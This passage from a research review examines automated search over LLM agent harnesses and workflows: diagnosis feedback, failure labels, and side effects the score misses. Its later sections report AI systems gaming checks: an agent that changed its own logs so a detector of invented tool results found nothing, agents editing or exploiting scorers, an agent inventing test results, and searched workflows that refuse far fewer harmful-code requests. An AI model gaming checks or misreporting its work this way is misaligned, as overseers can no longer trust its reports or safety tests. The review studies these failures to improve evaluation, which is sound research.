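| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

The weakest model has more room to improve than the strongest ones, but it often doesn't load a skill or follow its instructions. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one run, it identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer message, which the software rejected. When it did load a skill, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus, according to a model acting as judge. An engineer who saw no improvement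 might therefore discard a good edit to a skill that the model had never loaded.

Taking the highest of three gains also makes the benefits look too large. Two of the three proposers slightly lowered Haiku's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, but Haiku's recorded benefit is 2.4 points. The experiment also doesn't fully separate writing updates from using them, because each proposer worked from the traces of the model it was helping. A model whose failures are easy to understand may get better updates, which would count as a greater ability to benefit. The design already requires 30 pairs and six baselines, or 36,000 runs on the two 500-task benchmarks at one run per task. Giving the same finished harnesses to every model would separate the two abilities better without further searches.

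## Does better diagnosis lead the search to better designs?

A proposer given only a design's score, such as 61%, has little basis for choosing what to change. It could presumably choose better if it were also told that the design's second query keeps repeating the first. Most newer search methods therefore give the proposer some account of what went wrong, such as raw traces, a written summary, labels for kinds of failure or a list of known faults. Producing that account uses computation that could have gone into testing more designs, so it is worthwhile only if the search then finds a design that does better on held-out tasks for the same total computation.

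### Scores, summaries and full traces

Lee and colleagues compared three versions of Meta-Harness on their text classification tasks. In all three, the proposer could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. One version gave it nothing else, another added summaries written by a language model, and the full version let it open the complete traces. These are the accuracies on the search tasks, in percent, along with the number of harnesses that beat a plain prompt without examples:

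| What the proposer could read | Median harness | Best harness | Harnesses better than a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 39 |

The median is the most useful comparison here because one lucky harness barely changes it. The median harness found with traces beat the best harness found in either version without them. Summaries added nothing, perhaps because the model writing a summary has to select details before it is clear which ones will matter.

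The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Each row seems to come from a single search, in which later harnesses build on earlier ones, so one good early find can raise the accuracies across the whole row. They also come from tasks the search used, and Lee and colleagues give no test scores for harnesses found without traces.

Besides evidence of faults, traces also show the proposer what the questions look like. A proposer with only code and scores may never see a question. Part of the 15-point gap could therefore come from knowing the task better, and the comparison can't separate this from better diagnosis.

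Even a careful diagnosis can lead to a bad edit. In the search on TerminalBench-2, the proposer based each of its first six harnesses on a specific theory, and all six scored below the starting harness. For the fourth, it had noticed that agents must confirm twice that they have finished, and that running any command to check their work cancels the first confirmation. It found the two lines of code responsible and pointed to a task on which agents had spent 30 to 60 steps rechecking finished work. It removed the lines, but the new harness still scored below the starting one. The theory may well have been right about those runs, but the edit affected every other run too.

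After six failed edits, the proposer made the winning one, which lists the working environment for the agent. It chose this edit largely because the scores of the failed edits suggested leaving the existing parts of the harness alone.

### Failure labels as feedback and as the result

The 14 failure modes in MAST give a search more detail than a score and much less to read than a trace. In December 2025, the group at Berkeley that created MAST tested this use of it on the blog of ADRS, a project on using AI for computer systems research. Cemri, Pan and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and the software keeps versions that score well. They started with a team of three agents that write, test and review small programs, such as chess and Sudoku games. A language model marked the failure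 modes in each trace, and the search tried to maximize

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of failures per trace. The original team had 38 failures on six tasks, or 6.3 per task, for a score of 0.136. After 46 rounds, the score was 0.50, which means about one failure per task. The post describes this as seven times fewer failures, although its own figures give a little over six.

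The edits look reasonable. The search gave the coder the instruction "Do not plan, review, or explain," added a fourth agent to verify the work, addressed each message to particular agents, and added a syntax check before the code review. But the same labels guided the search and measured its success, and the post doesn't report whether more of the finished programs worked. A coder that no longer explains itself will be labeled as disobeying its role less often, whether or not its chess program runs. The new verifier checks that the code and tests have valid syntax and that the tests mention one of the code's functions, but it never runs the tests.

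Another search could change the number of agents. It removed the tester and the reviewer and added a second coder. The score again rose to about 0.5, but the team's programs were worse. The score rose because a team that does no checking makes no checking errors, so the score alone doesn't show whether a team has improved.

*Automating Algorithm Discovery* (part 2), a follow-up post from February 2026 by Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues, compared two searches over designs for an agent team that solves olympiad math problems. The only feedback in one search was whether each answer was right or wrong. The other search received MAST labels from a model that also knew whether the answer was right. Neither search could remove the verifier. Each ran for 50 rounds on 20 problems, and the researchers then tested the resulting designs on 100 other problems. The design found with right-or-wrong feedback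 solved 25%, and the one found with MAST labels solved 33%.

This experiment is much better, but small. With 100 problems, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, which doesn't include the variation between search runs, since each search was run only once. The designs also differ in how much work they do. The search with MAST labels produced a chain of seven agents, including one that solves the problem again from scratch, while the other search mainly added math tips to the solver's prompt. Part of the gain could come from the second attempt, although the average response time rose only from 7.90 to 8.08 seconds.

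The scoring rule published with the post can also score a wrong answer above a right one. It multiplies the MAST score by 1.2 when the answer is right, so a right answer with one labeled failure earns 0.6, while a wrong answer with no labeled failures earns 1. The rule works only if the labeling model finds at least one failure in nearly every wrong answer.

### Choosing where to make the repair

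A diagnosis can also determine which part of the harness the proposer edits. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a search method built on this idea at Airbnb. In each round, a language model groups the failed runs by root cause and labels each group as a problem to fix in the prompt, in the middleware that handles tool calls, or in both. The proposer then writes one edit to the prompt, one to the middleware and one that may change either. Each middleware edit must follow one of three patterns: correct a malformed tool call, reject it with an explanation, or block a call until the agent has completed a required earlier step.

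In the retail tasks of τ²-bench, for example, agents sometimes attached an item to the wrong order when a customer had several, got an unhelpful error message and tried again. PRISM added code that records which items belong to which order and returns the correct order. In the telecom tasks, the agents knew how to use the tools but not when to transfer a customer to someone else, so PRISM added a checklist to the prompt.

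GPT-5.4-mini did the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the edits. Zhao and colleagues planned 16 searches for each method on each benchmark, using four different batches of failures, and dropped any searches that crashed. On retail and telecom, they counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four of its attempts, which is stricter than pass@4, where one success is enough. On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, PRISM raised the held-out score by an average of 14.2 points, from 51.0%. The average gains were 14.9 points on retail, from 18.2%, and 10.1 points on telecom, from 6.1%.

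An average can hide searches that do harm. A simpler method in the same comparison, which keeps an edit whenever the validation score rises, gained 23.0 points in its best retail search and lost 13.5 in its worst. Zhao and colleagues therefore also estimate what a team would get if it ran several searches, deployed the harness with the best validation score, and was unlucky:

$$\text{RelLift}_{95}(B) = Q_{0.05}\big(\Delta_{i^*}\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i \le N_B} G_i.$$

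Here $N_B$ is the number of searches that fit within budget $B$, $G_i$ is the validation score of the harness from search $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is its held-out gain. $Q_{0.05}$ is the 5th percentile, the value that the gain falls below 5% of the time. For PRISM, this value was 12.0 points on BFCL, 10.1 on retail and 7.8 on telecom. These estimates come from resampling at most 16 real searches, so they can't fall below the lowest gain observed, and the true risk could be greater. The 95% interval for the retail estimate runs from 5.4 to 21.6.

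Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of PRISM one at a time. These are the average held-out gains, in points, with MIPROv2 for comparison:

| Version | BFCL | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 14.2 | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| Groups failures but doesn't assign them to a part of the harness | 5.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Middleware edits may take any form | 6.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| No record of which tasks earlier versions fixed or broke | 10.0 | 12.8 | −0.3 |
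| MIPROv2, with the same three patterns for middleware | 7.6 | 8.3 | 7.3 |

Grouping failures by cause was not much use by itself. Without the assignment step, PRISM gained less than MIPROv2, which doesn't group failures. The diagnosis seems to have become valuable when PRISM used it to choose where to make the edit.

But assigning the groups may also have helped by making the proposer keep trying middleware, which has little to do with diagnosis. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that proposers without guidance mostly edit text. When they removed the structure that guided edits in their search method, 91.5% of the edits changed only wording. A version of PRISM that assigned groups at random would show how much the accuracy of the labels matters, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

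The telecom column is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers scored the full version by a different procedure from the reduced ones. PRISM's repairs for telecom changed only the prompt, not the middleware, yet the full version gained 10.1 points and a version restricted to prompts gained 6.8. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the two searches taking different paths.

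### Keeping a list of faults

PRISM analyzes each round's failures and records which tasks each version solved. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) records the faults themselves. A diagnostic agent searches the traces from the latest round, compares successful and failed runs, and reports recurring problems, with evidence and a likely cause for each, but doesn't suggest repairs. The software matches each problem to a running list, which shows whether the fault is active, apparently fixed, confirmed fixed after two rounds without it, or back again. The list also records what earlier edits tried and what happened. The proposer then picks a few faults, chooses the earlier version that is the best starting point for repairing them, and changes at most three components.

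With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both proposer and agent, ADIAS averaged 78.4% on the held-out tasks of five benchmarks, compared with 62.6% for the best competing search. Jiang and colleagues tested reduced versions on three of the benchmarks. Their τ-bench tasks involve customers returning goods, and TextCraft is a game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts objects from them:

| Version | τ-bench returns | ALFWorld | TextCraft | Average |
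|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADIAS | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 88.8 |
| No diagnosis after each round | 78.1 | 63.4 | 76.0 | 72.5 |
| No web search for background at the start | 75.0 | 82.8 | 61.0 | 72.9 |
| Traces and diagnoses, but no list of faults | 65.6 | 60.4 | 32.0 | 52.7 |

Removing the diagnosis lowered scores by 16.3 points on average. The difference on τ-bench is one task out of 32, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the other two benchmarks. Each figure also appears to come from a single search, which selected its final design using only 15 validation tasks. The drop of about 31 points on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks is far too large to be sampling error in the test, but a second search might have produced a rather different number.

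The version in the last row did worst, even though its proposer could read every trace and every diagnostic report. On TextCraft, agents kept typing "get quartz" where the game requires "get 1 quartz." The search without the list kept returning to its high-scoring versions and reorganizing their prompts, and it never identified the missing number. The full version identified the faulty commands as a recurring problem, and its harness corrected them.

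That version works much like Meta-Harness, so the result seems to conflict with the large benefit Lee and colleagues found from full traces. Their proposer, Claude Opus 4.6, may have been better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash at finding what matters in a large archive, and their classification runs are much simpler than a long game. But the proposer can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for every method they compared on GAIA2, a set of assistant tasks on a simulated phone, and Meta-Harness scored 53.2%, compared with 53.0% for the harness it was supposed to improve. Both unfavorable results come from researchers presenting a competing method, but they suggest that access to full traces is not enough on long tasks.

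Park and colleagues also compared thorough diagnosis with quick diagnosis. In their AutoSaddler method, an agent explores the failed traces and the harness code, considers several explanations and then writes the edit. In the quick version, a model reads the trace and gives a reason for the failure in a single call. After 25 rounds, thorough diagnosis had led to 13 edits that improved the score on the tasks they were written for, and quick diagnosis had led to 5. On the 300 held-out tasks, the final harness scored 62.0% with thorough diagnosis and 57.8% with quick diagnosis.

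However, a second search with thorough diagnosis scored only 58.6%, 3.4 points below the first. This difference between two runs of the same method is almost as large as the 4.2-point difference between thorough and quick diagnosis. Testing the edits mattered more than diagnosis. When Park and colleagues kept the thorough diagnosis but removed the validation tasks and the step that reviews what each edit fixed or broke, the score fell to 50.6%, below that of the original harness.

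### What if the proposer sees no failures?

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied the evidence while keeping most of the search the same. They used Qwen3.5-9B both to answer questions and to rewrite the prompt. In each of 20 rounds, the software ran one prompt on 20 training questions and formed five groups of three results, and the proposer wrote a new prompt from each group. A new prompt went on to full validation only if it beat the old one on its own three questions. Nine versions of the search differed in what the proposer could see or how the software chose among the new prompts. Here are five of them, with average held-out gains in points:

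| What the proposer sees | All five datasets | Without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| A balance of failures and successes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| A random mix | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| No examples, but new prompts must pass the three-question test | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No examples and no three-question test | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Showing only failures was best on average, mostly because it raised accuracy on LiveBench-Math from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, it did worse than a proposer that saw no examples but had its prompts tested. The fairest way to judge the value of examples is to compare the random mix with the tested prompts written without examples, because both used the same kind of test. The prompts written without examples scored only 0.8 points higher on average, and the random mix did better on some datasets.

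Showing only failures also makes the three-question test easier to pass. The old prompt got all three questions wrong, so on datasets without partial credit, a new prompt needs only one right answer, possibly by luck. Some of the advantage of seeing failures may therefore come from sending more prompts to full validation.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the failures-only search lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. In the first test pass, the model used the search's prompt to correctly answer 14 questions it had missed with the original prompt, but it missed 19 it had previously answered correctly. A difference of five questions could easily be due to chance. The other strategies that rewrote the GPQA prompt also lowered accuracy, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the loss doesn't seem specific to learning from failures.

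The version with no examples and no small test ranked best on average for how often it improved on its starting prompt, yet its final prompts gained only 1.4 points. There are two likely reasons. Each round starts from a prompt on the Pareto front, which may be much worse than the best one so far, so beating it is not always progress. This version also has more chances to record an improvement, because it sends a new prompt to full validation in almost every round, while the others often have none that qualifies. The number of successful edits can therefore be a misleading measure of how well the proposer diagnoses failures.

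Zhou and Cheng ran each combination of strategy and dataset only once. Every run had the same number of rounds, but the amount of computation varied. Repeated tests of an unchanged prompt differed by up to 1.3 points. The ranking of the nine strategies could easily change in a second experiment, especially with a stronger model.

### Does a diagnosis have to be correct?

Even the best methods for identifying the step responsible for a failure miss the labeled step in about half of failed runs. A search can tolerate mistakes that would mislead an engineer repairing a single run, because the software can test the edit that follows from a wrong diagnosis and discard it if it doesn't help.

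How much accurate diagnosis matters therefore depends on how good the testing is. Suppose that 10% of proposed edits would help, and that a small test accepts 60% of the helpful edits and 20% of the others. Only a quarter of the accepted edits will be helpful. If better diagnosis raises the share of helpful proposals to 30%, more than half of the accepted edits will be helpful. With a perfect test, every accepted edit would help in both cases, and better diagnosis would only save runs.

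A search also looks for faults that recur, so it can combine many uncertain diagnoses. If ten runs fail for the same reason and the diagnosing model makes a different mistake each time it is wrong, the real fault will probably come up most often. But if the model tends to attribute failures to the step where an error became visible, grouping the failures will make that mistake look like a consistent finding.

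Some results suggest that a diagnosis can be useful without being right. The web search in ADIAS collects unverified guesses about how agents are likely to fail on a benchmark, before the proposer has seen any failures. Removing those guesses lowered performance almost as much on average as removing the diagnosis of actual runs. In the study of prompts for the Web of Lies puzzles, incorrect instructions improved performance. A wrong diagnosis may still help if it leads the proposer to write a generally better prompt.

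A wrong theory probably could not have led to the repair for "get quartz" or to the code that matches items with orders. Repairs at one particular point in a harness probably require finding the actual fault. The skill this takes may vary by task. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Opus 4.7 with the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B as PRISM's proposer, the average gain on retail was 16.7 points, slightly more than with Opus. On BFCL, where the repairs depend on exact argument names and formats, the same change turned an average gain of 14.2 points into a loss of 1.5. However, the proposer also writes the edits, so a poor result could come from bad code as well as bad diagnosis.

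None of these comparisons measured how often the diagnoses were correct. AHE's predictions come closest, but they were about the effects of edits rather than the causes of failures.

An experimenter could test whether better diagnosis leads to better designs by planting known faults in a working harness. In the encyclopedia system, for example, the planted fault might cut every article off after 500 words. The proposer would receive the true cause, its own diagnosis, a plausible but wrong diagnosis of the same length, or no diagnosis. Everything else would stay the same, including the traces it could read, the number of runs and the rule for accepting edits. Planted faults may be easier to recognize than natural ones, so the experimenter should also include natural faults whose causes have been confirmed by repeated replays.

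Each condition would need many searches. If results vary between searches with a standard deviation of 5 points, 16 searches per condition would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference between two conditions. Zhao and colleagues logged $64 per search for PRISM on the retail tasks with Opus 4.7. At that rate, the 64 searches would cost about $4,100, not including the final tests. If the wrong diagnoses worked as well as the true ones, it would be better to spend money on testing more edits than on more accurate diagnosis.

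## What does search change that its score does not measure?

A search that keeps the design with the best score also keeps everything else about that design. Suppose the encyclopedia system has a rule against looking up private addresses, and a search scores only correct answers. A version that breaks the rule more often may answer more questions correctly, and the search would then tend to choose it.

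The size of such a side effect depends on how closely the unmeasured property is tied to the score. If the two follow a joint normal distribution across $K$ designs, the top scorer differs from the average design in the unmeasured property by

$$\rho\,\kappa_K\,\sigma \quad\text{on average.}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the property, $\sigma$ is the property's standard deviation across designs, and $\kappa_K$ is the same factor that inflates a winner's score (1.87 for 20 designs). Suppose the rate at which designs refuse improper requests has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of −0.5 with the score. The highest-scoring of 20 designs will then have a refusal rate about 9 points below average. With no correlation, there is no systematic shift, but the winner's refusal rate could easily be 10 points above or below average. Later rounds build on the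 winner, so these shifts can add up.

Search can cause several problems that the score does not measure, and they need different tests. A design may score well without doing the task. It may do the task but lose a property that the score leaves out, such as refusing harmful requests. It may also gain accuracy in ways that make it much more expensive to run or harder to check.

### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

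A well-documented example comes from a coding agent that rewrites its own program. A *Gödel machine* is a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The search starts with a simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agent that proposes changes is therefore itself changed by the search, whereas in ADAS the proposer stays the same. The model's weights and the rule for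 picking parents are fixed.

After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new versions could edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and could make several attempts and choose the best. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so a large part of the improvement was not specific to SWE-bench.

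In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same search to reduce the agent's false reports of tool use. When the agent's log grew very long, its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that a set of tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, adds that the invented results stayed in the log, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. The researchers wrote a program to detect invented results and scored each version of the agent on three coding tasks, with a maximum average of 2 points.

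One version got a perfect score after only two edits without solving the problem. It had changed its own record-keeping so that the detector had nothing to find, although its instructions prohibited this. Another version made a real attempt, which included checking whether a tool had actually run, and scored 1.67. A search that returned the top scorer would have returned the version that defeated the detector.

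The archive stores each version along with the code change that produced it, so the researchers could see what the last edit had removed. Sakana AI says this record let them catch the problem quickly. The case was easy because there were only two edits to read. The evidence is also anecdotal. Sakana AI mentions "some cases" without counting them, and Zhang and colleagues report, without giving rates, that such cheating was more common when the agent could read the detector's code.

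A scorer that runs real tests can have the same problem. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for harnesses that write code which both works and withstands a known attack. In one version of the search, the proposer could read the scorer's raw error messages, and the software accepted any harness that did not lower the share of working code. This version scored 100% for working, secure code on its 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original harness, but the researchers read the runs and found that the code was not secure.

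The software restored the scoring files after every edit and isolated each run, so the winning harness had not rewritten the scorer. When Yu and colleagues removed those protections in another test, the agent edited the scoring program and the search reported 100% on every measure. Jiang and colleagues also keep the scorer outside the files their proposer can edit. This prevents direct tampering, but the winning harness shows that a search can still exploit a scorer it can't edit.

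User ratings can also be a poor measure of an agent's behavior. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that stored past cases and their ratings. Its behavior was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety fell sharply. This was a single simulation with ten test requests, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

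### Losing a property outside the score

Shao and colleagues also measured whether a workflow that gets better at coding remains as safe. They ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval, the coding test, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. They then tested the original single-call workflow and the best new one on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful software that had no part in the search. Afterward, they added an instruction about safety to the new workflow. These are the results, in percent:

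| Workflow | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a single call | 36.3 | 54.4 |
| Best workflow from the search | 5.6 | 83.1 |
| The same workflow with a safety instruction | 13.1 | 77.5 |

The new workflow generates three solutions independently, and another model call chooses among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step can favor more detailed solutions. In one case it chose a working harmful program over a harmless imitation, although nothing in the workflow looks dangerous.

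Repeated attempts could explain much of the drop in refusals. If each attempt is refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three are refused only $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of the time. A workflow whose final step always picks a program when there is one would therefore refuse about as rarely as the new workflow did. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, because a model refuses some requests more readily than others. All three would then be refused more than 4.8% of the time, so other changes in the workflow may have contributed.

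People also build workflows that make three attempts and choose one, so this loss of safety is not unique to automated design. But a search can add such a step because it improves coding, without anyone considering its effect on refusals. Shao and colleagues did not test a hand-built version of the same workflow, which would have shown whether the search reduced safety further.

Judging by the percentages, the safety test contained 160 requests, so the fall in refusals is much too large to be due to chance. But the result comes from one model, one search and one safety benchmark, and another search might find a workflow with a different effect. With the safety instruction, only nine fewer attacks succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance.

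Stored experience affected refusals even more in another of their tests. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it used strategies from its earlier work, and 54.4% afterward. Telling it to treat those strategies as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

Nobody appears to have repeated the AFlow experiment. Follow-up studies have mostly looked at other parts of an agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests memory and tools, and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares attack success before and after an agent accumulates experience. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies learned skills, including the risk that an agent learns an unsafe procedure under a harmless label such as "monitoring" and then applies it to an ordinary monitoring request.

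Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, argue that a fall in average safety doesn't show that self-modification caused any particular failure. They paired personal assistants that could revise their instructions, memory rules or skills with assistants that could not. In the cases they report, the self-modifying assistants had safety failures while their partners stayed safe, and a language model judge traced those failures to earlier revisions. The self-modifying assistants also completed more tasks in nearly every comparison.

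The pairing is an improvement, but Das and colleagues used an automated procedure that rewrote tasks to find cases where the self-modifying assistant failed and its partner did not. The contrast between the two therefore partly reflects how they chose the cases, and the results don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use.

Search does not always worsen a property that its score leaves out. On the secure-coding benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, better harnesses often improved function and security together. When they ran Meta-Harness and scored only whether the code worked, security rose by 3.3 and 3.6 points on the two sets of search tasks. On held-out tasks of a less familiar kind, security was 3.4 and 7.1 points lower than with the original harness. Each held-out set had about 30 tasks, so these losses amount to only one or two tasks and are weak evidence of harm.

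### Paying for accuracy with cost and complexity

Kumar and colleagues remark that searches focused on quality often produce complex and costly workflows. That remark describes earlier research and is not a measurement, but their own experiments do measure cost. These are averages over eight tasks that involve reasoning, planning and medical calculations:

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 100 questions |
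|---|---|---|
| Hand-built workflow and functions | 55% | $0.49 |
| Self-planning agent with hand-built functions | 44% | $1.15 |
| Self-planning agent with learned functions | 54% | $11.17 |
| Learned workflow with hand-built functions | 69% | $0.37 |
| Learned workflow with learned functions | 76% | $0.73 |

The self-planning agent with learned functions is about as accurate as the hand-built system but costs 23 times as much to run. One task, on the rules for basketball contracts, accounts for most of the extra cost, but the agent still costs between eight and nine times as much without that task.

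The last two rows show that automated design can also be cheap. The workflows in those rows came from a method that repeatedly revises a program and keeps the edits that improve its accuracy. Their accuracy figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Kumar and colleagues report the round that scored best on the tasks used for comparison. Even so, the expense seems to have come from letting an agent plan its own steps with the learned functions, rather than from learning the functions.

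A search can also include cost in its score. Kumar and colleagues searched for designs with the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost. On murder-mystery puzzles, they found some with similar accuracy at about a seventh of the cost.

Search can make a system cheaper to run but harder to understand. On three of the eight tasks, the searches produced programs that never called a language model, some hundreds of steps long. Most worked well on new questions, but the programs bypassed the functions that the designer had provided to make the system modular and easy to inspect. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking" and leave auditing such programs to future research. Since the programs mostly gave correct answers, the main loss is that they are harder for people to check, which the experiments did not measure.

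### Tests that can find these changes

One remedy is to give each important property its own score. Yu and colleagues keep several harnesses during the search, each chosen with a different balance between function and security. They judge a harness $H$ by its largest weighted shortfall:

$$g(H) = \max_j\,\lambda_j\,\big(z_j^* - f_j(H)\big).$$

Here $f_j(H)$ is the harness's score on property $j$, $z_j^*$ is the best score so far on that property, and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. Lower values of $g$ are better. Suppose the best scores so far are 90% for working code and 80% for secure code. Harness A scores 90% and 50%, and harness B scores 70% and 68%. A has the higher average, but with equal weights this rule ranks B higher, because B's largest shortfall is 20 points and A's is 30.

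On one benchmark, the full method raised security by 36.6 points on the search tasks and by 20.0 points on the less familiar held-out tasks. The rule itself may account for little of the gain. In a comparison on the search tasks, the rule led to working, secure code 76.7% of the time and a weighted average did so 70.0% of the time, a difference of two tasks out of 30.

*SHE* (2026) also reports a benefit from making safety a search target. The average success rate of attacks fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, while the system's utility score rose. On AgentHarm, a safety benchmark that the search had not used, the resulting harness had the lowest harm score of the methods compared.

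Once a property is part of the score, however, the search can also exploit flaws in how the score measures it. A second scorer that is built differently and kept out of the search can catch this. For the agent that invented test results, this second scorer could compare the agent's claims with a separate record of the commands that ran.

Regression tests check whether a new version has lost something that an earlier version could do. They need to cover properties outside the main score. Jiang and colleagues keep a running list of faults that marks when one returns, but only if it shows up in the tasks being scored. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) found that harness search leads to more success on some tasks and less on others, so a stable average can hide losses.

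*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested the effect of broader checks in 288 matched comparisons. Each began with a program that already did its permitted work correctly, so the useful improvement left was reducing its running cost. The search checked edits on a limited set of tests until the fourth of 12 rounds, then used all the public tests. The researchers measured safety separately, through effects hidden from the search. On tasks involving consent, safety fell at first and recovered after the checks broadened, especially when the original editor kept making the changes. A guard that blocked unauthorized actions prevented harm, but programs could still leave permitted work undone, so safety and correctness need separate tests.

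Repeated runs matter most when a failure is rare. If a search raises the rate of some harmful action from 1% to 3%, detecting the change with 80% probability takes about 760 runs of each version. Shao and colleagues needed far fewer because the change they found was so large. Finding out whether the search method tends to cause a problem also requires repeating the search, because more runs of one winning design show only how that design behaves.

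Reading code and traces is the best way to find out how a design got a suspiciously good score. It exposed the agent that defeated its detector and the harness with the false 100% security score. It would have been less useful for the AFlow workflow, whose code looked harmless until researchers tested it with harmful requests.

A language model can do some of this reading. Yu and colleagues use one to reject edits that seem to fit only the search tasks. They show it the edit and the proposer's diagnosis but not the failed runs, because a model that sees a real failure can justify almost any edit that addresses it.
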